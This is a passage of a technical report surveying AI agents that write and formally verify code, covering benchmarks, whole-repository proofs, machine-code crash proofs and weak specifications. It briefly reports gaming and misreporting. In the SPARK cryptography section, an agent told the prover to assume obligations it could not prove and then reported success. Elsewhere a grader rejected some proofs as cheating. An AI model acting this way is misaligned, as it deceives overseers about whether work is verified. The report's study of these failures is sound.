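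VeriContest is much larger, with 1,006 problems in its current version. Its end-to-end task starts from a description in ordinary language and requires a specification that agrees with the reference, a Rust program that passes the tests, and a proof that Verus accepts. GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding on 6.8% of problems. On the separate steps, it succeeded 98% of the time for the program, 57% for the specification and 14% for the proof. If the steps succeeded independently of each other, the end-to-end rate would be about 8%, so the low result is roughly what one would expect from the separate rates, with the proof as the main obstacle.

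VeriContest's end-to-end task is what this report calls joint generation, so the 6.8% isn't directly comparable with the 31% that GPT-5 reached on the Verus part of the vericoding benchmark. VeriContest has no task that supplies the specification and requires both program and proof. Its models also had only one attempt, compared with five in the vericoding benchmark. Specification writing was also weak in Stanford's *VeriBench*, where agents turn Python programs into verified Lean. The best agent's files all compiled but covered only about 10% of the required theorems.

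### Better models or better tools?

Between September 2025 and November 2026, both the models and the software around them changed. Serbanuta and colleagues at the verification company Asymptotic ran a test that separates the effects of these changes. They gave nine models the same ten VeriContest theorems, with the same instructions and a limit of ten official checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all 43 attempts, while its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, succeeded in 48 of 50. Ten theorems are a small sample, but the difference is so large that the newer model must account for most of it.

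The same researchers also gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original task, in Verus and without agent tools. They chose the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowed ten attempts at each. Opus proved 49 of them, but only 18 on the first attempt. Under similar conditions, GPT-5.5 had proved 48.5% of a representative sample of 200 problems after ten rounds of repair. The problems given to Opus were probably harder, so this result also suggests a large improvement in the models.

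AI systems also succeed far more often when they can use feedback to correct their work. Ganguly and colleagues cite tests in which general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, made 128 independent attempts at each Verina proof, and none proved more than 20% of the tasks. Agents that revise their work using Lean's error messages have all proved at least 84%. These tests used different models, but VeriContest shows a similar effect within one model. GPT-5.5 scored 20.5% with ten independent attempts and 48.5% when it repaired its errors.

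*AlgoVeri* found that for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, repair worked no better overall than the same total number of fresh attempts, and long chains of repair often did worse. The model's success rate stopped rising after about three rounds of repair, whereas Gemini's rate in Dafny nearly tripled over 15 rounds.

How an agent organises its work makes a smaller but useful difference. *P³* (2026) compares agents that write the program first and then prove it with agents that plan the two together. On the Verina tasks, with the specification supplied, joint planning raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 60.8% to 72.0% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 68.3% to 74.6%. This supports Bursuc and colleagues' decision to let models revise program and proof together. An Opus agent with Lean tools but no special strategy solved 68.8%. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had solved 15.3% of the same tasks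 in a plain loop with five attempts.

By the end of 2026, models had largely overcome their disadvantage in Lean on these benchmarks. The complete results on AlgoVeri and VeriContest are both in Lean, where models had done worst in 2025. Lean's explicit proofs evidently did not set a fixed limit on how often models could succeed.

### What a success rate hides

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. The following results are all from tests described above.

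| Test | The system writes | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 in Verus | Proof | 1 | 13.8% |
| The same, on 200 problems | Proof | Up to 10 rounds of repair | 48.5% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, Opus 5.5 in Lean | Proof | Up to 40 official checks | 100% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, GPT-5 in Lean | Program and proof | 5, in most cases | 17.9% |
| Ganguly and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Lean | Program and proof | Up to 10,000 turns per run, with restarts | 100% |

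What counts as an attempt also varies. Opus 5.5 had 71% of its Lean proofs accepted at the first official check, but it could run Lean on drafts without limit before that. In *Eureka*, the first run solved 66 of the 77 AlgoVeri tasks, and the rest needed at least one restart from saved work. The service had no time limit, and its instructions told the model that the statement was provable and that it should keep going.

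Money and time may be more useful measures to a user than the number of attempts. With a limit of ten cents per task, the service would have solved 68% of AlgoVeri's tasks. The median task took 49 minutes, including failed runs. On VeriContest, Opus 5.5 needed a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof, though the programs were already written.

A low success rate can also mean that a model stopped too soon. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Haiku 5.5 ten of the theorems that had been most expensive to prove. It stopped without a proof on every one within about two minutes at its lowest effort setting, but proved all ten at its two highest settings.

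A model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training, a problem called contamination. VeriContest's reference proofs in Verus have been public since May 2026, before Opus 5.5 was released, so the model may have partly remembered some of the 49 Verus proofs. The Lean results are better evidence because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed. The model might still have remembered a useful invariant from the Verus version, but it had to write a new proof that used it.

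AlgoVeri is more likely to overlap with training data, since its algorithms appear in standard textbooks. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that such overlap could have raised their results. Their best counter-evidence comes from a 2026 mathematics benchmark about random processes, on which the service proved 111 of the 114 theorems that used only existing definitions. That makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for its general skill at proof, but doesn't show how much the model had already learned about particular algorithms.

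**Faulty specifications.** A weak specification makes a task easier. GPT-5 solved 38% of the 4,006 Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues excluded from their main comparison, about twice its rate on the others. Including those tasks would have raised the headline rate for Lean from 27% to about 36%. In a sample of solved tasks from the main comparison, roughly 9% of the specifications were still too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

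Other mistakes make a task impossible. In December 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had reached 96.8% on Verina's proof task. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, explains that this figure counts 160 of the 189 statements that Aristotle proved (84.7%) and 23 that it refuted with counterexamples. A year later, Ganguly and colleagues reported proofs of 188 statements and a refutation of the remaining one. Nobody can prove a statement that has a counterexample, so at least 22 of the statements must have changed in between, and the two results are for different versions of the benchmark.

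Translation adds a similar uncertainty to the complete result on VeriContest. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate every Verus specification for their own tool before turning it into a Lean theorem. They ran 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications against test cases and had an agent review many of the others. They found none that was wrong or weakened, but the agent reviewed only a sample of 40 from two groups totaling 178 specifications.

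A program can meet a correct specification without using the algorithm the user asked for. In *AlgoVeri*, models sometimes proved a simpler version of the requested algorithm. For example, Union-Find, a data structure that tracks which items belong to the same group, can use path compression to make later searches faster, but a version without it gives the same answers and can meet the same specification. Ganguly and colleagues checked the specification and the proof, but did not report the additional judgement of whether each program used the requested algorithm. Their 77 out of 77 is therefore comparable with the first figure in each cell of the AlgoVeri table, and some of the 77 programs may be slower than intended.

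Most single-function tasks are small enough for a model to work on the whole problem at once. *Vero* instead tests agents on whole repositories. The strongest agent met over 80% of the individual specifications, but the best configuration completed only 27 of 43 repositories when it had to write both the code and the proofs.

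## Whole programs: writing new code or proving existing code

An AI system that has to prove an existing program correct must work with the algorithm it is given, even if the proof is difficult, while a system that writes a new program for the same specification can choose an algorithm that is easier to prove correct. For a whole program, this choice can determine whether the system finishes the proof, but the new program may be slower than the old one.

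### One specification, two algorithms

Suppose a specification requires a function to return b^n, for whole numbers *b* and *n* with *n* at least 0. The simplest program sets *r* to 1, then loops *n* times, multiplying *r* by *b* on each pass. The loop's invariant is that *r* equals b^i after *i* passes. Each pass preserves this because b^i · b = b^(i+1).

A programmer who cares about speed would use repeated squaring instead. That program has three variables, which start as *r* = 1, *x* = *b* and *e* = *n*. As long as *e* is above 0, it multiplies *r* by *x* if *e* is odd, then replaces *x* with x² and halves *e*, rounding down. For *n* = 1,000,000 it needs at most 40 multiplications instead of a million. Its invariant is

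r · x^e = b^n.

The invariant *r* · x^e = b^n holds at the start because 1 · b^n = b^n. If *e* is even, a pass replaces x^e with (x²)^(e/2), which is equal. If *e* is odd, one factor of *x* moves into *r* and an even number of factors remains. When *e* reaches 0, x^e is 1, so *r* is b^n. The proof also uses (x²)^k = x^(2k), which may need a helper lemma proved by induction.

In vericoding, the AI system can write the first program and finish quickly. In auto-verification, it may receive the second program and have to work out an invariant that appears nowhere in the code. But it doesn't have to design a program, and it can't break code that already works.

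DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs released in 2024, became a standard test of this skill. It removes the invariants and other hints from each program, and the model has to put back enough of them for Dafny to accept the program. The best model in 2024 succeeded on 68% of the programs. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues reported 89% for the best single model and 96% for all their models together, which left little room to measure further progress. DafnyBench also consists of separate algorithms, so it couldn't measure how well models cope with larger software.

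### Vero's 43 repositories

*Vero*, from August 2026, tests both writing new code and proving existing code correct, using the same repositories for each. Its 43 tasks are Lean repositories based on real projects, 30 from popular Python libraries and 13 from projects in Dafny, Verus or Rocq. The projects range from data structures to blockchain protocols and distributed systems. AI agents translated them into Lean in stages, and a person reviewed each stage's output before the next began. The repositories contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications in total, an average of about 17 functions and 63 specifications each.

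For example, a specification for a ledger of bank accounts requires that creating an account that doesn't exist yet and then looking up its balance gives 0. This requirement involves three functions: one creates an account, one tests whether an account exists, and one returns its balance. If an agent changes how the ledger stores accounts, it may have to repair the proofs about all three.

Each specification is a statement about any set of implementations, so the same statement works in both task modes. In the proof-only mode, the agent has to prove it about reference implementations that the benchmark supplies. In the code-and-proof mode, which is vericoding, the agent writes the implementations too. (The format also lets an agent prove that no program could meet a specification, which helped the benchmark's creators find mistakes.)

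A repository counts as complete only if the agent proves every specification. Partial scores would be misleading, especially in the code-and-proof mode, where the agent's own code may violate a specification it left unproved. Each agent had 90 minutes per repository and could freely edit files and run Lean. The table shows how many of the 43 repositories each agent completed.

| Agent | Code and proof | Proof only |
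|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

Being free to write the code may have helped the strongest agent slightly, but it didn't help the other three, which together completed 12 repositories in the code-and-proof mode and 18 in the proof-only mode. Each figure comes from one run per repository, so a difference of two could easily be chance. Ten repositories were not completed by any agent in either mode.

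More time would probably have changed the lower rows more than the top one. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort had completed 25 of its 27 repositories after 45 minutes, while both Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out.

### Why the last specifications are the hardest

The strongest agent proved 87.3% of all specifications in the code-and-proof mode and 85.8% in the proof-only mode. If it had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each specification, it would complete a repository with 63 specifications about once in 5,000 tries. It completed 27 of the 43 repositories in the code-and-proof mode, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain repositories. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories still had more than ten unproved specifications.

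*Vero* attributes this clustering to missing invariants and lemmas that several specifications share. Suppose a bank's specification requires that no series of transfers changes the total amount of money in the ledger. The proof might need the following chain of helper lemmas:

1. One transfer leaves the total unchanged.
2. Adding an amount *d* to one account's balance raises the total by *d*.
3. The sum of a list equals the sum of its first part plus the sum of the rest.

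The first lemma relies on the second, which relies on the third. Other specifications, such as those for deposits or fees, would also need the second lemma. An agent that never proposes that lemma could fail on all of them, and retrying each specification separately wouldn't help much.

To measure the effect, the researchers took repositories that GPT-5.5 had completed in the proof-only mode and counted the length of the lemma chain behind each specification. They then checked how often the same specifications were proved in the other seven combinations of agent and mode:

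| Lemma chain in GPT-5.5's proof | Proved in code-and-proof runs | Proved in proof-only runs |
|---|---|---|
| No helper lemma | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Four or more levels | 50.6% | 39.1% |

A long chain is partly a sign that a specification is hard. But the complete solutions also had a distinctive structure. In 80 of the 82, at least two specifications used the same helper lemma, and in 65, at least five did. Helper lemmas typically made up more than 70% of the lines of proof. Complete solutions had about as much program code as incomplete ones but roughly twice as much proof.

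Surprisingly, specifications that mentioned another module were barely harder than the rest. Those that called the same function more than once failed 11.7 percentage points more often than others in the same repository, and those that used a supplied helper definition failed 14.9 points more often. Specifications requiring an output to cover all the relevant inputs failed most often, at 47.1%. This property concerns the whole output, so an agent can't prove it by working through the cases of a single function call.

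The agents also seldom changed the code, although they were free to. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort typically wrote its 65 lines of implementation in the first 30 minutes and mostly added proof after that. When they got stuck on a proof, the agents generally kept working on it instead of making the program easier to verify. Better instructions may change this, since planning the program and proof together raised success rates on the Verina tasks.

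The stronger and weaker agents failed in different ways. The two Claude models never attempted a proof for about 78% of the specifications they left unproved. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort got further, but a third of its unproved specifications failed because the code or proof didn't build, and the grader rejected another 14% as cheating.

### What a simpler algorithm gains and costs

In five of the code-and-proof runs, across three repositories, the researchers found that an agent had replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one. The new programs met the same specifications but were slower. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these five runs, but only 201 when they had to use the reference algorithms.

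These cases show that an agent can fail to prove existing code correct and still deliver a correct program with the same specified behaviour. All of them involved a substitution, so they don't show how much an average project would gain. The agents hadn't cheated, because the specifications didn't require speed.

A user who needs the speed can require it, for instance by writing a specification that limits the number of steps. Or the user can keep the simple program as a reference and have the agent prove that a faster one always gives the same result. For b^n, the agent would have to prove that repeated squaring agrees with repeated multiplication, which takes much the same invariant as before. The agent still has to do the hard proof, but the user has a correct program in the meantime and loses only time and computing if the attempt fails.

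Agents sped up lean-zip, the compression library, in roughly this way, so verified code doesn't have to remain slow.

### When experts have already supplied the lemmas

Much of the difficulty in *Vero* is deciding which lemmas to prove. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested agents on projects where experts had already chosen the lemmas. Their main target was Iris, a large Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Proofs in Iris are notoriously hard because they have to account for every order in which the threads might act, and a single lemma can take an expert days.

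The Aria system gives one lemma at a time to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, without telling it how to approach the proof. Rocq checks the proof, and if the proof fails, the agent receives the failing step and the goal left open. It can try up to 30 times. Aria blocks any edit that adds an axiom, marks an unfinished proof as admitted, or imports another library. It also checks that the agent hasn't dropped or altered the lemma, and stops tactics that run forever.

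Aria proved every lemma it attempted:

| Project | Lemmas proved |
|---|---|
| The four core modules of Iris | 4,257 |
| Safety of Rust's standard library types, such as those that control access to shared data | 217 |
| reglang, a library about regular languages | 318 |
| Parts of Iris that nobody had yet carried over to Lean | 72 |

On reglang, earlier language-model provers proved barely one lemma in eight. They mostly made the model follow a fixed strategy, such as predicting one tactic at a time, and Kan and colleagues credit their success to removing that restriction. Opus 4.7 is also a far stronger model than those systems used, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

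A difference in the tasks helps explain the contrast with the 27 of 43 repositories in *Vero*. An Aria agent could read the definitions and earlier lemmas in its file. The developers of Iris had spent a decade arranging those lemmas so that each one followed from the ones before it. The agent had to prove only the next lemma, whereas the agents in *Vero* had to work out the whole sequence themselves. The Aria agent may also have remembered some of the original proofs, since Iris is public. The 72 Lean lemmas are better evidence of skill because no Lean version existed to copy, although the corresponding Rocq proofs did.

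Existing software with a well-organised proof is therefore in a much better position than software without one. Most software has no proof, and the largest auto-verification project so far had to start from machine code.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes joint work with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes widely used software.

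The project took its specifications from the existing fuzz tests. Each fuzz test has an entry point, usually a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's input to the library. The theorem for each entry point is that no input makes the program crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property more fully, saying that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

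The proofs, which are about machine code for RISC-V processors, total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). That is about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. A binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or some 33 lines per instruction, according to a Russian news report (OpenNET, 2026, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*).

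By comparison, the seL4 proof had about 23 lines per line of C, and it established that the kernel meets its specification, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. One line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so Claude's proofs are very long for what they establish. However, the length hardly matters to the user. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is right, the contents of its proof don't matter in principle, as long as it has one. In practice, a very complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory, and a badly organised one may be hard to repair after the code changes.

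**Bugs found during the proofs.** An attempted proof fails if some input crashes the program. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of these bugs, a buffer overflow in the XML-reading library libexpat, now has an entry in the public register of security flaws. Anthropic writes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

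The programs therefore did not stay entirely unchanged. Claude had to repair the code first, because nobody can prove that a faulty library never crashes. The theorem covers the repaired version and gives no guarantee to people who still run the old one.

The specification "never crashes" works for existing code but is almost useless for vericoding, because a program that ignores its input and exits immediately would satisfy all 239 no-crash properties. An agent asked to write an XML parser from this specification alone could return a program that parses nothing.

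The same property is valuable for an existing library, because the library already does its job and the proof adds a guarantee to what people know from years of using it. A partial specification can therefore be enough for auto-verification, but in vericoding the AI system decides whatever the specification leaves out. This difference shrinks if the system may change the existing code. A patch that disabled the faulty feature would also stop the crash and make the theorem true, so someone still has to review the patches or test that the library works as before.

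**Limits.** The guarantee covers only the specified entry points, so a function that no fuzz test reaches could still crash. It holds only if the project's models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux are accurate. It doesn't cover machine code compiled for x86 processors, though the bug fixes help x86 users too.

Claude also proved a stronger property of one existing program. OpenNET describes a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compressed data format, conforms to the published standard. Conforming requires producing the right output, so a program that does nothing would fail. The same project also generated new code, an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust with Verus as the verification tool.

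### A verified copy of Python's interpreter

Another way to verify existing code is to translate it into a proof assistant's language and prove properties of the translation. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) did this with CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 translated its functions into Lean line by line.

One of these functions calculates how many numbers a Python range contains. If the range counts up from `lo` in steps of `step` and stops before `hi`, the answer is 1 + (`hi` − 1 − `lo`) / `step`, rounded down. From 2 to 10 in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 7/3, which rounds down to 3, for the numbers 2, 5 and 8. The C code uses integers that wrap around to 0 after 2^64 − 1. The Lean copy has to do the same, or a proof about it could miss the errors that very large numbers cause.

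The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. An agent that hadn't written the copy then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, had passed, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas in 613,318 lines of Lean.

A theorem about the Lean copy applies to the original code only if the two behave alike, and the evidence for that is testing. They could still differ on an untested input, so the guarantee is weaker than one about machine code. The advantage is that the Lean copy follows the source closely, so a programmer can compare the two side by side.

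Anyone can confirm a bug by running Python, so the bug reports don't depend on the copy being perfect. The project produced 418 reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways that ordinary Python code could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

CPython would also be hard to replace. Andrews and Zhang note that Python has no precise written definition, and in practice the language is whatever CPython does. The reference manual leaves out many odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while being looked up in it. A new interpreter could meet any specification based on the manual and still break programs that depend on CPython's behaviour in those cases.

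### New security software in Ada/SPARK

Cryptography is a much better area for new code, since public standards define what most of it must do. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents wrote and verified a large collection of security software in SPARK, the version of Ada designed for verification. The collection includes encryption algorithms, network protocols and a certificate authority, and many of these parts work together in a messaging program that runs without an ordinary operating system.

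A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the agents' code, specifications or proofs. The agents wrote the formal specifications themselves from requirements in ordinary language or the text of a standard, so by the usual definitions this is joint generation rather than vericoding. SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove, discharged 49,280 proof obligations for about 78,000 lines of code. About a tenth of these belonged to a hash map, a data structure for looking up values, whose code and specification came from people.

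The total combines proofs of very different strength:

| Software | What GNATprove established | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519 | The functions compute the specified results | Official test values |
| Post-quantum schemes, such as ML-KEM and FrodoKEM | No run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array | Official test values |
| IKEv2, TLS 1.3 and SSH, which protect network connections | No run-time errors in the protocol code | Connections to existing software, such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH |
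| The hash map | It behaves like an abstract map from keys to values | Unit tests |

Agents could prove that the code's results were correct only where the mathematics was simple enough to describe in SPARK. For example, the proof for X25519, a method for agreeing on a secret key, compares the fast code with a plain description of arithmetic modulo 2^255 − 19. The SMT solvers couldn't settle two proof obligations elsewhere in the collection, so the agents proved those in Isabelle.

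The remaining code has only the kind of guarantee that Claude gave the 123 fuzzed libraries. For newly written code that is a bigger weakness, because nobody has years of experience with it. Two errors show the difference:

- **SSH.** SSH derives its encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. GNATprove accepted the code because no specification mentioned the order. Even the opening exchange with OpenSSH succeeded, since it didn't use the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed.
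- **FrodoKEM.** One function always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proof and the smallest version's official test values both passed. The test values for larger versions exposed the mistake.

Both corrections came from comparing the new code with something independent. OpenSSH was especially useful because it wasn't based on the agent's misunderstanding of the standard. Anyone replacing an old program should therefore keep it for comparison, even if the new program has a proof.

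When the agent couldn't prove some obligations in the first version of ML-KEM, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. The supervisor noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid this. Later, the agent excluded code from verification in many places. An automatic ban wasn't practical because code that handles network connections sometimes has to be excluded, so people still had to check the exclusions. Besides speed, the proofs also didn't cover maintainability. The agent duplicated FrodoKEM's code for each version of the scheme instead of writing it once, which makes later changes harder.

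ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. A junior developer had spent about six weeks on a comparable FrodoKEM implementation and a proof that it has no run-time errors, while the agent's version took about six hours of supervision. Philipp calculates a 40-fold saving in developer time from this, or 20-fold after counting review and preparing the agent's instructions. This is a single comparison with a junior developer, and most of the collection has only the weaker kind of proof, so it gives little indication of how much effort proving full correctness would take.

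### When to rewrite and when to prove what exists

The strongest agent in *Vero* did about equally well at writing new code with proofs and at proving existing code, so for current agents the ease of the proof is rarely enough to decide between them. The choice depends more on how well people can specify the program and how much they would lose by replacing it.

Proving existing code is usually better than writing a replacement when many people depend on behaviour that nobody has written down, as with CPython, or when one limited property is worth having by itself. Users of libexpat, for example, gain a lot from a proof that no input can crash it, and that proof doesn't require a complete specification of XML. Replacing the library would require one, and would also mean finding out which of its quirks other programs rely on. Proof attempts also reveal bugs in the software people are running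 now, which a rewrite doesn't do.

A rewrite makes more sense if the program is fairly small, its specification is nearly complete and a slower version would be acceptable. Cryptographic functions often meet the first two conditions. A rewrite is also worth trying if agents have repeatedly failed to prove the old program correct and nobody has found a bug that would explain the failures. The algorithm may be the obstacle, as in the five *Vero* runs where agents proved 49 more specifications with simpler code.

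People writing new code can also choose a language and structure suited to proofs. A research note from zkSecurity describes agents that write RISC-V assembly code together with proofs in Lean, so the proved code doesn't have to go through a compiler before it runs. The programs are meant for systems that publish cryptographic evidence of a computation instead of its details. Mistakes in these systems can be almost impossible to diagnose afterwards, which justifies the extra effort. Few people would want a whole application written in assembly, even by an agent.

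The choice also depends on how often the program will change. The seL4 team needed about a person-year to repair its proof after adding one feature. Langley suggests that with enough automation, programmers may no longer need to organise proofs so carefully to survive such changes. That is plausible, but *Vero* doesn't test it and lists maintenance as future work. With an existing program, every release can require new proofs for changes made by people who weren't thinking about proofs. A team that lets agents rewrite both code and proof can avoid some of this work if the specification stays stable.

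It is often best to rewrite only part of a program. In a program that receives compressed files, for example, agents could write a new decompressor for the published format and prove that its output is correct. They could leave the surrounding code unchanged and prove that it doesn't crash. The new decompressor would need a specification that covers everything the surrounding code relies on, including how it handles damaged files.

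## How a specification can be wrong, and how to test it

A proof checker compares a program with its specification, so it can't detect a mistake in the specification itself. Such a mistake can let a wrong program pass or make a correct one fail. The first is worse, because the proof succeeds and the user has no reason to look further.

### Vacuous and weak specifications

A specification is vacuous if every program satisfies it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, test AI-written Verus specifications for two forms of this. If P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, the two forms are

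P ≡ false and Q ≡ true.

A specification places no constraint on a program's output if its precondition is always false, because no input satisfies it, or if its postcondition is always true, because every output satisfies it. In the second case, the verifier still checks some other properties, such as whether the program stays within the bounds of its arrays.

A precondition that is never true can be hard to spot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. One system had to translate the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 · 5 = 45). It declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated claim can be proved even though the original is false. If a function had such a precondition, the mistake would show up when verified code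 tried to call it, because the precondition couldn't be proved. It could go unnoticed if only unverified code called the function, since that code doesn't have to prove preconditions.

A weak specification rules out some wrong programs but not all of them. Suppose a sorting function's only postcondition is that the output is in increasing order. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, since the program could return a list of zeros. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. In Dafny, with input *s* and output *r*, this is `multiset(r) == multiset(s)`.

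*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a postcondition for the largest-number function that requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for every list satisfies it, so a verified program can return 0 for [5, 3, 7]. The postcondition is also too strong, because a correct program returns -2 for [-4, -2] and would fail it.

Strengthening a precondition makes the guarantee weaker, because it then covers fewer inputs. If `Largest` required a list with at least one positive number, the faulty program that starts from 0 would verify. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a case that combines this mistake with a weak postcondition. The Java function `changeCase` switches letters between lowercase and uppercase and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it, and the verifier OpenJML accepted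 the function. But the precondition excluded characters such as "+" and "~", which the function handles correctly. The postcondition covered only lowercase letters and accepted any uppercase letter as the result, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" could satisfy it.

### Specifications that are too strong or contradictory

A specification is too strong if it rejects programs that the user would accept. For example, a user may want any position where a number occurs in a list. If the specification requires the first position, a program that returns the last one fails. The AI system can still succeed by writing a different program, so the mistake may only create some extra work.

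In the extreme case, the specification is unsatisfiable, meaning that no program can meet it. The specification of `Largest` would be unsatisfiable without its precondition. *Vero* had a less obvious case in a key-value store. The store's specifications covered every possible function for comparing keys, including absurd ones. One specification required that a strictly ordered list of keys contain no duplicates. If the comparison function returns "less" for every pair, even a list with the same key twice counts as strictly ordered, so the requirement is false whatever the implementation does. The fix was to require that the comparison function obey the usual laws of ordering.

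Specifications can also be jointly inconsistent, meaning that each is satisfiable but no program satisfies all of them. Another *Vero* repository decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in which the character "=" serves as padding. One specification required the decoder to recognise "=" as padding, but another required it to reject every character whose code lies between those of "9" and "A", including "=". Manual review missed the conflict, and Lean's type checker does not check for such conflicts. An AI agent found it while trying to write the program.

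### Copied algorithms and missing requirements

A specification that repeats an implementation makes the proof easy, but it can contain the implementation's errors. Suppose someone defines the "largest" number in a list as the result of starting from 0 and switching to each bigger number as it comes up. A program with the same loop provably meets this specification, but both give 0 for [-4, -2], where the correct answer is -2. To avoid this, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, told the model that wrote their specifications not to use recursive definitions, so that it would state properties of the answer rather than a way to compute it.

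Most specifications also omit something the user cares about, usually speed or memory use, because pre- and postconditions normally describe only inputs and outputs. One *Vero* repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its 409-line reference program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is efficient. Three of the four agent configurations instead wrote a 164-line program that lists every possible assignment and picks one with the lowest cost. This program meets every specification, but for 12 workers and 12 jobs it has to list 479,001,600 assignments.

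A third omission is a limit on side effects. Suppose a version of `Largest` takes an array that it may modify. In Dafny, a postcondition about the array normally refers to its contents after the call. The program could therefore overwrite every element with 0 and return 0, which is then the largest element. The simplest fix is to remove the permission to modify the array, since Dafny then rejects any program that writes to it.

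### How common weak specifications are

Bursuc and colleagues looked for weak specifications in their vericoding benchmark by inspecting five randomly chosen solved tasks for each combination of language and data source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and a further 15% were poorly translated from another language. The Dafny solutions had few problems, apart from some trivial programs that met weak specifications. Many of the Verus specifications had become weak in translation, and some of the Lean ones had been weak in the original source.

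The sample contained at most about 120 tasks, and small sources counted as much as large ones, so these figures are only a rough guide to the whole benchmark. The researchers also inspected only solved tasks. Such a sample probably overrepresents weak specifications, because they are easier to satisfy, and it can't include unsatisfiable ones.

AI systems that write their own specifications make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 files that Verus had accepted and in which an AI system had written both the specification and the proof. They tested each specification for vacuity, ran it against examples, and compared it with a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. About 1.5% were vacuous. Roughly a quarter of the files failed with a concrete counterexample or a proof of vacuity as evidence. Another 29% failed only because Verus could not prove that the specification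 matched the reference, and some of these specifications may be correct. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are much weaker than current ones.

A high acceptance rate can result from bad specifications. Wang and colleagues compared two systems, AutoVerus and StarVerus, using GPT-4o with worked examples in the prompt. Verus accepted 77.0% of AutoVerus's files and 73.4% of StarVerus's, but about 13% of AutoVerus's specifications had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

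### Accepted proofs without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three things people may mean when they call AI-written code verified: the verifier accepted the file, the proof concerns a stated specification, or the specification captures what the user wanted. They measured how often code meets one of these conditions but not another.

In their first experiment, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a 2025 method by Yue Li and two co-authors, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each problem in three collections of programming exercises, and graded the results at three levels. At level 1, Dafny accepts the file. At level 2, the program also has at least one postcondition. At level 3, at least one postcondition names a predicate or function from a separate specification file.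 The rates for levels 2 and 3 are shares of the accepted files.

| Level | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Dafny accepts the file | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| 2: it has a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| 3: a postcondition names part of the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The method's prompt largely explains the low rates. Its example program has no postcondition, only a main routine with `expect` statements, which give the right output for a few inputs. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. So for most of the files, Dafny proved that the program terminates and performs no illegal operations, but nothing general about its answers. The programs were mostly good, and 92.6% of those written for HumanEval passed its tests.

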